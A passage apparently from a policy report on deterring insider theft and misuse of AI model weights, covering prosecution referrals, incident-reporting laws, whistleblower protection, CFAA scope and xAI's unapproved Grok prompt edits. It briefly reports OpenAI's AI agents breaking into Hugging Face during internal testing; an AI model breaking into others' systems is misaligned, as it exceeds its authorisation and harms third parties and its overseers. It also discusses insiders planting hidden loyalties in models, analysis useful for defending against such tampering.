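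Referring a case to prosecutors is a stronger form of delegation, because the developer can't take the case back. A standing rule could require the general counsel to call the FBI within 24 hours of finding evidence that an employee has copied weights outside the company's systems. The call should come before anyone negotiates with the suspect, so that insiders have less reason to steal weights to bargain with.

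Prosecutors don't share the developer's worries about customers and investors, but they have limited staff and their own priorities. In May 2026 Craig Missakian, the US Attorney whose district includes San Francisco and Silicon Valley, said trade-secret theft involving foreign adversaries was among his top priorities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Silicon Valley Prosecutor Targets Foreign Corporate Spying* (2026). An insider with a Chinese buyer should therefore fear a referral more than an insider who wants to impress a competitor in California.

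The earlier figures allow a rough estimate of a referral rule's effect. In the fraud survey, 72% of referrals ended in a guilty plea or conviction. If the same rate applied to thefts of weights, an insider facing automatic referral would, after detection and proof, have a 72% chance of the full $20 million sanction and a 28% chance of losing $6 million in pay and shares instead. The expected sanction would be 0.4 × (0.72 × $20 million + 0.28 × $6 million), or about $6.4 million, enough to deter a $5 million theft.

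But the $20 million figure assumes seven years in prison. If the insider expects about one year, as Linwei Ding received, the full sanction is worth $8 million and the expected sanction falls to about $3 million. These figures leave out the damage a conviction does to a career, which could make up the difference. A referral rule makes the developer's threat to refer the case credible, but it doesn't control how severe a sentence the courts impose.

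Managers can also weaken the rule without breaking it. If it applies only after "confirmed theft", they can leave the investigation unfinished. A trigger recorded in logs, such as a transfer of weight files to an unapproved machine, would be harder to avoid. It would also catch some honest mistakes, so the rule would need an exception for transfers that security staff can explain within a few hours. Even after making a referral, a developer can hand over evidence slowly; the Alfozan referral worked quickly partly because OpenAI wanted it to.

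### Which incidents a developer must report

A legal duty to report incidents could remove part of a developer's reason for keeping a theft quiet, because officials would learn about it whether or not the developer punished anyone. Existing duties cover fewer thefts than one might expect.

| Rule | Thefts of weights it covers | Misuse it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Unauthorised access, alteration or copying that results in death or bodily injury | Misuse that causes a catastrophe as the law defines it | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
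| New York's RAISE Act, as amended, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | Much the same as California's | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Serious cybersecurity breaches, including the copying of weights out of the company | Misuse that leads to serious harm, such as a death or a disruption of critical infrastructure | 5 days for a breach, 2 to 15 days for other harms |

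California's SB 53 doesn't require a developer to report the case that matters most for deterrence, in which an engineer copies a model's weights and the developer discovers it a month later, before anyone has used the copy to hurt someone. The threshold for reporting misuse is even higher, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

New York's legislature originally passed a broader rule in 2025, which covered weight theft that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if that harm hadn't happened yet. The amended version closely follows California's definitions, so it appears to exclude a theft that has injured nobody.

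The European code is the only one of the three that clearly covers a theft before it causes injury. Its signatories also agree to describe what they have done or intend to do in response. None of the three rules requires anyone to punish an insider, however, and a developer reporting under the code could write that it had dismissed the thief or only that it had changed its passwords.

The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and Meta declined to sign it. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, but it defines a serious incident by the harm caused, so it is uncertain whether the EU could fine a company for failing to report a theft that hurt no one. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. A developer that expects publicity to cost it tens of millions of dollars might rather risk that fine than report a theft.

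Federal law has no equivalent duty, although several bills would create one. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to report incidents and preserve forensic records, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require them to report safety incidents involving their models. The lawmakers behind both bills were worried about what AI systems do, such as the attack OpenAI's models carried out on the AI company Hugging Face during internal testing. As Nextgov describes them, neither bill names theft of weights by a person as a reportable incident.

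The White House may create a broader reporting duty. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced in October 2026, is to consider whether AI laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to media accounts of its charter in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. An employee's theft of weights would ordinarily count as a security breach. The group has 120 days to submit its findings, so they should be ready in early 2027.

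The federal government could weaken the state laws. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state regulation of AI in court, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. If it succeeded against California's or New York's law, that law's reporting duty could disappear along with its other provisions.

Reporting thefts makes the threat of punishment more credible if the public sees the reports than if only officials do. Suppose punishing a thief costs the developer $30 million, of which $20 million comes from publicity. If the law made every theft public, the developer would bear the $20 million even if it settled, so punishing would add only $10 million. By the reputation inequality, it would then punish if staff had at least a 16% chance of learning the outcome, instead of 56%. But California keeps incident reports out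 of public records. A confidential report leaves most of the $20 million as an extra cost of punishing, although an official who reads it may ask what happened to the thief.

Mandatory reporting can also discourage investigation. A developer has to report only what it knows about, so managers who want to avoid a report have a reason not to investigate a suspicious transfer closely. Requiring developers to keep access logs for years would help, because an auditor or prosecutor could later show what managers should have noticed.

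### Publishing what happened to offenders

To inform its staff without naming anyone, a developer could publish each year the number of confirmed breaches of each kind, the sanctions it imposed, the number of cases it referred to prosecutors, and how long each decision took. An outside auditor would compare this report with security logs and personnel files, so that managers couldn't hide a theft by recording the thief's departure as an ordinary resignation.

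A published record could raise the chance that staff learn the outcome from 20% to 80%, while adding less publicity than a named case would. In the earlier illustration, that increase was enough to make the developer punish, assuming, optimistically, that a known punishment prevents $50 million of future losses. If it prevents $22 million, the developer would still settle unless a public reporting duty had already cut the extra cost of punishing to $10 million. The two measures therefore work better together than either does alone.

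Publishing outcomes can backfire if the punishments were mild. In September 2013 the inspector general of the US National Security Agency sent Senator Charles Grassley a letter about staff who had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems. It described 12 cases since 2003 without naming the offenders, several of whom had spied on partners or former partners. Some resigned or retired before the agency could discipline them. An employee reading the letter might conclude that the agency caught people, but that those who left quickly could escape punishment.

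A developer can announce that it will publish a record of its sanction decisions before it knows what the record will contain. This gives managers more reason to make decisions they can defend, because they know staff will read about each one. If the developer publishes only in years when it looks firm, staff will soon learn that a missing report means it was lenient.

If a developer has one attempted theft a decade, its published record of sanctions will have no new cases in most years, and when one does appear, colleagues will guess who it was. Six developers with the same rate could publish a joint record, which would contain a new case about every 20 months. That would protect identities better and give staff more examples. But a lenient developer could go unnoticed unless the record showed at least the range of sanctions that different companies had imposed.

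From 2027, California's emergency services office must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents that developers report. Insiders will probably learn very little about punishment from it, because it will cover only incidents that caused serious harm or showed a serious loss of control, and the law doesn't require developers to say what happened to the people responsible.

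### What the federal government does about insiders

The US government has focused more on insiders at AI companies during 2026, but mostly in ways that would help developers screen staff or help prosecutors bring cases. None of its measures requires a developer to carry out a sanction.

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, mentions insider risk only once. It creates a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, subject to protections that address insider risk, among other things. Those protections apply to the government's access, not to how a developer treats its own engineers.

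The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That could apply to an employee who used a restricted model for hacking. It is less useful against an employee who copied weights they could already access through their job, because the instruction concerns illegal access with the help of AI and doesn't name the trade-secret laws used against Ding.

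Three days later Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI. The partnerships may include help with vetting personnel. Agencies can check foreign contacts and finances in ways employers can't, so their help could keep out some of the people punishment deters least, such as trained spies. Companies can decline, though, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the June order's similarly voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers don't take part.

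Vetting could also provide a sanction that a developer can't waive. If access to weights required a government clearance, officials could revoke an offender's clearance after a breach, even if the developer wanted to keep that researcher. The offender would then be barred from similar work at every company that required the clearance. NSPM-11 offers assistance with vetting but doesn't create a clearance. A clearance requirement would also exclude some foreign researchers who have done nothing wrong, which may be why developers haven't asked for one.

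An executive order of 29 September required agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order imposes no obligations on companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026).

A Justice Department memorandum of 13 October matters more for referrals. It created a task force to coordinate the department's criminal and civil cases involving super intelligence, recommend enforcement priorities and write guidance on prosecutions, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Its members include representatives of the FBI and the department's National Security Division. There is also political interest in AI espionage. After Alfozan's arrest, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, warned that companies "need to be wary" of both commercial and state-sponsored espionage, as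 Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*.

Coordination could make prosecutions slower as well as more likely. The task force asks local prosecutors to notify it when they want to open an investigation, and again before they seek charges or settle. The National Law Review points out that this tends to slow investigations and gives companies' lawyers another place to make their case. A notification that took two days would have been too slow to stop Ding's flight to Beijing.

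The task force also takes over the work of another task force that challenges state AI laws. So the officials who coordinate prosecutions of insiders may also be trying to overturn the state laws that would reveal some incidents.

The memorandum also provides for guidance on how to evaluate companies' compliance measures. If prosecutors, under that guidance, gave credit to developers that preserve evidence and refer thefts within days, a promise to prosecute would be easier to keep, because a developer with weak security would have less to fear from calling the FBI.

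## False accusations, whistleblowers and self-reporting

A rule that stops managers from withdrawing a sanction also stops them from sparing someone who did nothing wrong. Suppose a developer has 3,000 staff, three of whom are stealing or misusing models, and installs a monitor that flags 90% of offenders and 1% of innocent employees. On average, the monitor would flag 2.7 offenders and about 30 of the 2,997 innocent employees. If the developer dismissed everyone it flagged, it would dismiss about 11 innocent people for each offender.

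The problem gets worse if the monitor runs often. If it ran every month and its errors were independent, an innocent employee would have an 11% chance of being flagged at least once in a year. In practice the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly, because some jobs involve moving large files at odd hours.

A second check helps a great deal. The table assumes that investigators examine everyone on the list, and that they have the same error rates as the monitor but err independently of it.

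| Stage | Offenders | Innocent people | Chance that a person in the group is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 3 | 2,997 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 2.7 | 30 | 8% |
| Also judged guilty by investigators | 2.4 | 0.3 | 89% |

Investigators who read the same logs as the monitor may repeat its mistakes, so they need independent evidence, such as an interview with the accused person's manager about what the work required.

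Punishing innocent people also weakens deterrence, because behaving well no longer guarantees that staff will avoid the sanction. This effect is small at these error rates, since an offender is still far more likely to be flagged than anyone else. The harm to honest staff is larger. If every flag brought the $20 million sanction from the earlier example, each honest employee would face an expected loss of $200,000 every time the monitor ran, and many would leave for a competitor.

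### Harsher penalties need stronger proof

Managers who know that a flag may be wrong will hesitate to punish someone severely because of it. The economist James Andreoni argues in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (1991) that decision-makers demand more proof when the penalty is harsher, because punishing an innocent person would be worse. The chance of punishment therefore falls as severity rises, and maximum penalties for every offense may encourage crime.

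A simple version of the argument runs as follows. Let g be the chance that the accused is guilty, L the harm managers see in letting an offender go, and H the harm they see in punishing an innocent person. They punish if

g × L > (1 − g) × H, or g > H / (H + L)

Suppose managers put L at $10 million and H at the loss the sanction causes the person punished. The third column of the table is an assumption about how often the evidence against a real offender is strong enough.

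| Sanction | Certainty managers require | Detected offenders against whom they have it | Expected sanction after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million | 38% | 90% | $5.4 million |
| $20 million | 67% | 75% | $15 million |
| $60 million | 86% | 20% | $12 million |

In this example, tripling the sanction from $20 million to $60 million lowers the expected sanction by a fifth, to $12 million, because managers have enough evidence to impose the larger sanction in only 20% of cases. If they had enough evidence in 30% of cases, the expected sanction would be $18 million, and the larger sanction would deter more than the smaller one. Harsher penalties can therefore weaken deterrence, but whether they do depends on how strong the evidence usually is.

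A threat that deters offenders also makes a flag weaker evidence of guilt. If the number of offenders in the first example fell from three to one, the monitor would still flag about 30 innocent people, and only 3% of the people it flagged would be guilty.

Historical verdicts fit Andreoni's argument. Anna Bindler and Randi Hjalmarsson (2018) studied trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, from 1715 to 1900. They found that juries generally became more likely to convict people of an offence once it no longer carried the death penalty. Eberhard Feess and colleagues (2018) ran a laboratory experiment in which some participants could profit from an offence and others, acting as judges, decided whether to fine them. The researchers varied the size of the fine and the reliability of the evidence. Judges were less willing to punish when they were unsure who was guilty, and larger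 fines made them more reluctant.

Neither setting is much like a company. Jurors in capital cases had more reason to hesitate than a manager considering a dismissal, and the laboratory fines were small. Managers can also choose a milder sanction, whereas the laboratory judges could only punish or not. US prosecutors have a similar choice. David Bjerk (2005) found that under "three strikes" laws, which impose long mandatory sentences on repeat offenders, prosecutors became more likely to reduce a felony charge to a misdemeanour when a felony conviction would have triggered the long sentence.

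Insiders can predict that managers will hesitate to impose an extreme penalty on someone who may be innocent, which can make an extreme threat less credible than a moderate one. A developer can avoid this by making the first steps automatic and delaying any penalty until someone has tested the evidence. For example, it could suspend an engineer's access after any flag, so that an innocent engineer would lose an afternoon of work, and dismiss the engineer only if investigators find independent evidence.

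### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and the two sides still disagree about why. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the July incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

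The dismissals followed a leak inquiry. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. Security staff then called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on the messaging app Signal. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. The report says OpenAI dismissed all three a week later in simultaneous meetings.

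OpenAI first said that the three researchers had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). On 9 October it added that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. In a statement that Financial Express reproduces, it denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it would remain "extremely forgiving of our team making good-faith mistakes". A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

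All three researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says OpenAI told him in person that it was dismissing him over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as Forlini reports. Balesni says he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal on keeping models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

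Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked it to remove the access nearly a year earlier, and that she immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

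The two accounts could both be largely true. A researcher who discussed permitted subjects on an unapproved app would have broken a rule about communication channels without leaking a secret. But OpenAI alleges more than that, and outsiders cannot check this because the company has not published what information it says the researchers mishandled, who received it, or which rule each person broke. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that was a fireable offence (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026).

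OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. It may have good reasons for doing so in this case, since explaining a leak can disclose the secret again and accusing named people in detail risks a lawsuit.

Disappearing messages are weak evidence of guilt by themselves. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. If, hypothetically, 80% of leakers and 40% of innocent researchers used them, finding them on someone's phone would double the odds of guilt. In the monitoring example, this would raise an employee's chance of guilt from 8% to about 15%. A developer could avoid the ambiguity by providing an approved, recorded channel for talking to outside evaluators.

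### What colleagues could learn

The dismissals are better evidence of enforcement than a written policy, because they show that OpenAI will remove well-regarded staff even when doing so brings bad publicity and questions from Congress. But colleagues can learn much less from them about what they must not do. One colleague might conclude that OpenAI punishes leaks, another that it punishes the use of Signal, and a third that it punishes people who talk to auditors too much or argue too hard. Wang publicly drew the last of these conclusions and warned remaining staff that they "could be next, without being told why".

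This uncertainty discourages harmless conduct more than theft. The thief in the earlier example stands to gain $5 million, so a 2% chance of losing $6 million in pay and shares (an expected loss of $120,000) makes almost no difference. An employee who considers telling an evaluator about a weak safety test gains nothing personally, so the same 2% chance is a strong reason to keep quiet. As with OpenAI's old clause on vested shares, a threat with unclear limits may mostly silence people who never meant to steal anything.

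Some reports suggest that this happened. Korbak says former colleagues told him they were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. The researchers' open letter described staff as "unclear on where they stand", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. But these reports come from one side of the dispute, and measuring the effect would require an anonymous survey of staff.

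If employees really are afraid, thieves could also be less likely to be caught. ACFE's fraud surveys have long found that tips uncover more frauds than any other method, but people who are unsure of the rules may not report a colleague for fear of drawing attention to themselves. Wang also worries that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

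Anthropic was more explicit about what employees may share when it agreed in October to give METR staff access similar to an employee's. It told its employees to share information with METR staff, except in certain categories, such as model architectures. An employee who reads that rule knows they may describe a safety test but not the model's design.

### Disclosures that the law protects

Several laws limit how a developer can punish someone who discloses its secrets. Protection depends mainly on what the person discloses and to whom.

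| Rule | What the person may disclose | To whom | Does it protect the person's job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trade-secret immunity, since 2016 | Information about a suspected violation of law | Officials or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court under seal | Not by itself |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company | Yes, for staff who handle the most serious safety risks |
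| EU whistleblower rules, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, the authorities and, in limited cases, the public | Yes |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, still a bill | AI violations, security vulnerabilities and substantial dangers | Officials and people inside the company | It would |

The trade-secret immunity blocks criminal charges and lawsuits under trade-secret law, but only if the person disclosed the secret solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not cover a warning about a danger that breaks no law. Claiming the immunity also does not end a lawsuit at once. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee who had taken documents from an insurer said they were for his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts let the insurer's claim continue because the court did not yet have the facts needed to decide whether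 he qualified. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that leaves it out of an employee's agreement cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from that employee under the federal Act.

SB 53 forbids retaliation and makes it easier to prove. Once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern. But a report of danger is protected only if the danger reaches the law's catastrophic threshold. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) consider that threshold too high in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

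The protected recipients do not include outside evaluators or journalists. According to Nolan, Charlie Bullock of the legal research organisation LawAI wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to external safety groups, and that there probably shouldn't be one. Bullock withheld judgment on whether OpenAI was right to dismiss the three researchers. California law can protect internal reports, however, and Korbak and Balesni say they raised concerns inside the company. If either sued, the court would have to decide which conduct led to the dismissal, and OpenAI would probably have to reveal much of what it has kept private.

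European law goes further and requires an employer that dismisses someone after a protected report to prove that the report was not the reason. It also lets the person go public if the authorities fail to act on an earlier report or if there is an imminent danger to the public interest. The protection covers only information that the person reasonably thought necessary to reveal the breach. That would rarely include a model's weights, because an official investigating a dangerous model can ask the developer for access.

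Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, as Sayidali and colleagues report. Grassley's bill would protect employees and contractors who report weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology. It would therefore cover a security engineer who told officials that a developer's weights were poorly protected, and such reports could help prevent thefts as well as expose them.

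The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July, would replace the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to one sponsor's office (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Employees could lose the protections in California's SB 53 unless Congress included equivalent ones.

None of these rules excuses selling weights or posting them online, so they do little to weaken the threat of punishment for theft. They also give people with a grievance a safer alternative to publishing a model.

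### Lighter sanctions for people who come forward

Some insiders want to undo a breach before anyone notices it. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that people who report themselves should face a sanction slightly below the one they would otherwise expect. In the earlier example, a thief has a 40% chance of a $20 million sanction, an expected loss of $8 million. A guaranteed sanction of just under $8 million would be enough to make the thief report, while anyone planning a theft would face almost the same expected loss as before. The developer would save the cost of finding the thief, and the size of the sanction would no longer depend on luck.

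The case for leniency towards people who report themselves is strongest for accidents. Suppose the engineer in the earlier example who took weights home on a laptop realises the mistake. If the engineer sees a 10% chance of discovery and dismissal would cost $6 million, staying silent has an expected cost of $600,000. Under automatic dismissal, reporting would cost the full $6 million, so the engineer deletes the file and hopes nobody finds out. If reporting brought only a warning and a month without access to weights, most people in that position would report.

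Speed matters because the file is exposed for as long as it stays on the laptop. If a hacker has a 0.5% chance of reaching it on any given day, the chance of losing the weights rises to 14% after thirty days. Robert Innes (1999) extended the theory of self-reporting to harms that offenders can still clean up, and found that earlier cleanup is an additional reason for leniency.

US aviation already offers some leniency for self-reporting. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the regulator may still record the violation. This protection doesn't cover criminal acts or pilots with another violation in the previous five years. A developer could adopt these conditions with few changes.

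A developer that promises to forgive good-faith mistakes would also have to convince staff that the promise is real. OpenAI says it forgives such mistakes, but Wang says it dismissed her over email access after she had reported her own error. OpenAI maintains that it had other grounds. If so, the case is no evidence against its promise, but colleagues who know only her version may still decide that reporting a mistake is risky. A written rule listing the covered mistakes would be more convincing than a general assurance.

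Leniency is harder to justify for deliberate theft. But someone who copied weights on impulse and now regrets it may keep them if returning them brings the maximum penalty. The developer could offer dismissal without a lawsuit to anyone who hands over every device, names everyone they contacted and swears that no copies remain. The full penalty would apply if any of this proved false. Unlike terms negotiated with a thief, these would be set in advance and would not improve with the value of the stolen weights.

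The main objection is that insiders would treat leniency as insurance against getting caught. Suppose an insider copies the weights and waits to see whether the developer raises an alarm. There is a 60% chance that it doesn't, in which case the insider sells the file for $5 million. If it does, the insider returns the file and accepts dismissal, which costs $6 million. The expected gain is $3 million and the expected sanction is only $2.4 million, so the theft is worth attempting. If leniency ended as soon as an investigation began, the insider would face the $20 million sanction after an alarm. The expected sanction would then be $8 million, and the theft would no longer be worth attempting.

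Closing the offer early solves only part of the problem, because insiders differ in how likely they think they are to be caught. An insider who puts the chance at 10% expects to lose $2 million by staying silent, so they will not come forward to lose $6 million. Lowering the sanction for self-reporting below $2 million might persuade that person, but it would also reduce the penalty for anyone who steals with a plan to report themselves later.

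Experience with price-fixing suggests that leniency need not increase offending. Nathan Miller (2009) studied the US programme that spares the first company to confess to a cartel. Discoveries of cartels rose when the government strengthened the programme in 1993, then fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if fewer companies were forming cartels. But cartel members confess partly because they fear that a partner will do so first, and an insider who acts alone has no such fear.

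A developer can promise leniency only for the sanctions it controls. Prosecutors may still charge a person who returns stolen weights, and they would learn of the case quickly under a rule that sends every suspected theft to the FBI within a day. The developer could ask prosecutors to take the confession into account, but an insider with a good lawyer would want them to agree to that before saying anything.

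## Misuse by staff and executives who have authorised access

Misuse of a model is harder to prove than theft of its weights, because it often looks like legitimate work and the person's purpose may be the only thing that makes it a breach. The person is allowed to use the model, works on the company's machines and may take away only an answer they remember.

This makes misuse harder to detect and prove. Monitoring for large files leaving the company will not catch it. Logs record who typed a request and when, but not why. An accused researcher can say the request was a test, which will sometimes be true.

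The most ordinary cases would involve private gain or curiosity. An employee might run a side business on the company's chips, trade shares based on what an unreleased model reveals, or read a former partner's conversations with a chatbot. Other cases could be far more dangerous. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that staff may have "helpful-only" models, which lack the safety filters that public versions have. Staff also get the strongest models first. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026.

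An insider can also alter the model itself. ByteDance accused its intern of disrupting training runs, which causes visible problems. An insider could instead make a model favour a politician or a product, or give it a hidden loyalty to one person, and users might never notice.

### What Van Buren left outside federal hacking law

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes anyone who obtains information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding their authorised access. The maximum sentence in the most serious cases is 10 years in prison. Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether employees exceeded their access by breaking an employer's rules on computer use, until the US Supreme Court settled most of the dispute in the employees' favour in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

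Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a police database for a licence plate in return for about $5,000. The request was part of an FBI sting. He used his own valid login, although he had been trained not to use the database for personal purposes. A jury convicted him and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three.

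The argument was about the word "so". Under the Act, people exceed their access if they obtain information that they are "not entitled so to obtain". Prosecutors took this to include anyone who had no right to the information in the circumstances. The majority thought "so" referred only to the method of obtaining it, through a computer that the person may use. Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) gives the Court's example of an employee who may open folder Y but not folder X. The employee doesn't break this part of the law by opening Y for a forbidden purpose, but may break it by opening X. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, compared Van Buren to someone who trespasses by entering land for a purpose other than the one permitted.

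The Supreme Court majority worried that the prosecutors' reading of the federal anti-hacking law would make millions of people criminals for breaking workplace computer policies. Guilt would also have depended on whether an employer happened to word its policy as a limit on "use" or on "access", according to Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law*.

The Court described authorisation as a gate that is either up or down. In a footnote, it left open whether only a technical barrier counts as a gate, or whether a written ban can too. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a company that forbids its staff to open the games folder but doesn't lock it. An employee who opened the folder to play solitaire might, in theory, be committing a crime.

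A developer therefore has some influence over which kinds of misuse are federal crimes. Suppose 500 researchers can open an unfiltered model under a policy that allows only safety tests. Someone who uses it for anything else has broken the policy but probably not the hacking law. If the developer gives access only to the 20 people who run those tests, any of the other 480 who gets in has probably committed a crime, and prosecutors don't have to prove what the person wanted.

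### Which misuse is a crime

Other laws fill part of the gap, including California's computer-crime law, which is broader than the federal one. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), a federal appeals court held that California's law covers people who log in with a valid password and then take or use data improperly. One defendant was a Los Angeles police officer who had searched police databases for a private investigator, much as Van Buren searched for a licence plate. California's law exempts acts that are reasonably necessary for an employee's work, and some minor private use of an employer's computers.

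The federal Act also prohibits intentionally damaging data or programs without authorisation, under a separate provision that was not at issue in *Van Buren*. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), another appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT manager who deleted his employer's files, even though his job gave him the power to delete files.

No court appears to have applied these laws to an employee's misuse of an AI model, so the table gives only a likely reading of them. The conduct in every row would also breach an ordinary company policy.

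| Conduct | Federal hacking law | Other laws that might apply |
|---|---|---|
| Running a private business on a work model | Probably no crime | California's computer law, unless the use is minor |
| Reading a customer's chats through a tool the employee may open | Probably no crime | Privacy law, or California's computer law if the employee uses what they read |
| Trading shares on what an unreleased model reveals | Probably no crime | Securities fraud or wire fraud |
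| Asking an unfiltered model for help with a weapon | Probably no crime | Weapons laws, once the person takes real steps towards making one |
| Opening a model that the developer has blocked the employee from using | Probably a crime | California's computer law |
| Deliberately ruining a training run | Probably a crime, under the damage provision | California's computer law |
| Changing a chatbot's instructions without approval | Unclear | Usually none |
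| Secretly training a model to favour one person | Unclear | Fraud, if someone sells the model as neutral |

The last two rows are unclear because the Act's definition of damage includes harm to the integrity of a program or data. A prosecutor could argue that an unapproved change does such harm. The defence would answer that the model still runs and that editing it was the defendant's job.

The lack of a criminal penalty hardly matters for petty misuse. If an employee could make $50,000 from a side business but has $6 million in pay and shares to lose, even a 5% chance of dismissal means an expected loss of $300,000. The missing penalty matters more when the employee has little to lose, or cares more about the cause the misuse serves than about the job.

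### The unapproved changes to Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice blamed unapproved changes by staff for the behaviour of its chatbot Grok in 2025. Both changes were to the system prompt, the written instructions that a chatbot receives before it answers users.

In February, users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said that xAI reversed it once users pointed it out and that Musk was not involved. He didn't name the employee but described them as a recruit from OpenAI who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change. "We love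 everyone on the team, and people make mistakes," he added, according to eWeek.

Someone changed the prompt again at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Newsday (2025) reports that Grok began answering questions about baseball and streaming services with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, echoing views that Musk had shared. Nearly two days later, xAI said that the change had violated its policies and values, that someone had circumvented its review process, and that it had investigated thoroughly.

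In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The company named nobody and did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Grok generated a reply blaming "some rogue employee" when a user asked, but a chatbot's answer is not evidence of who was responsible.

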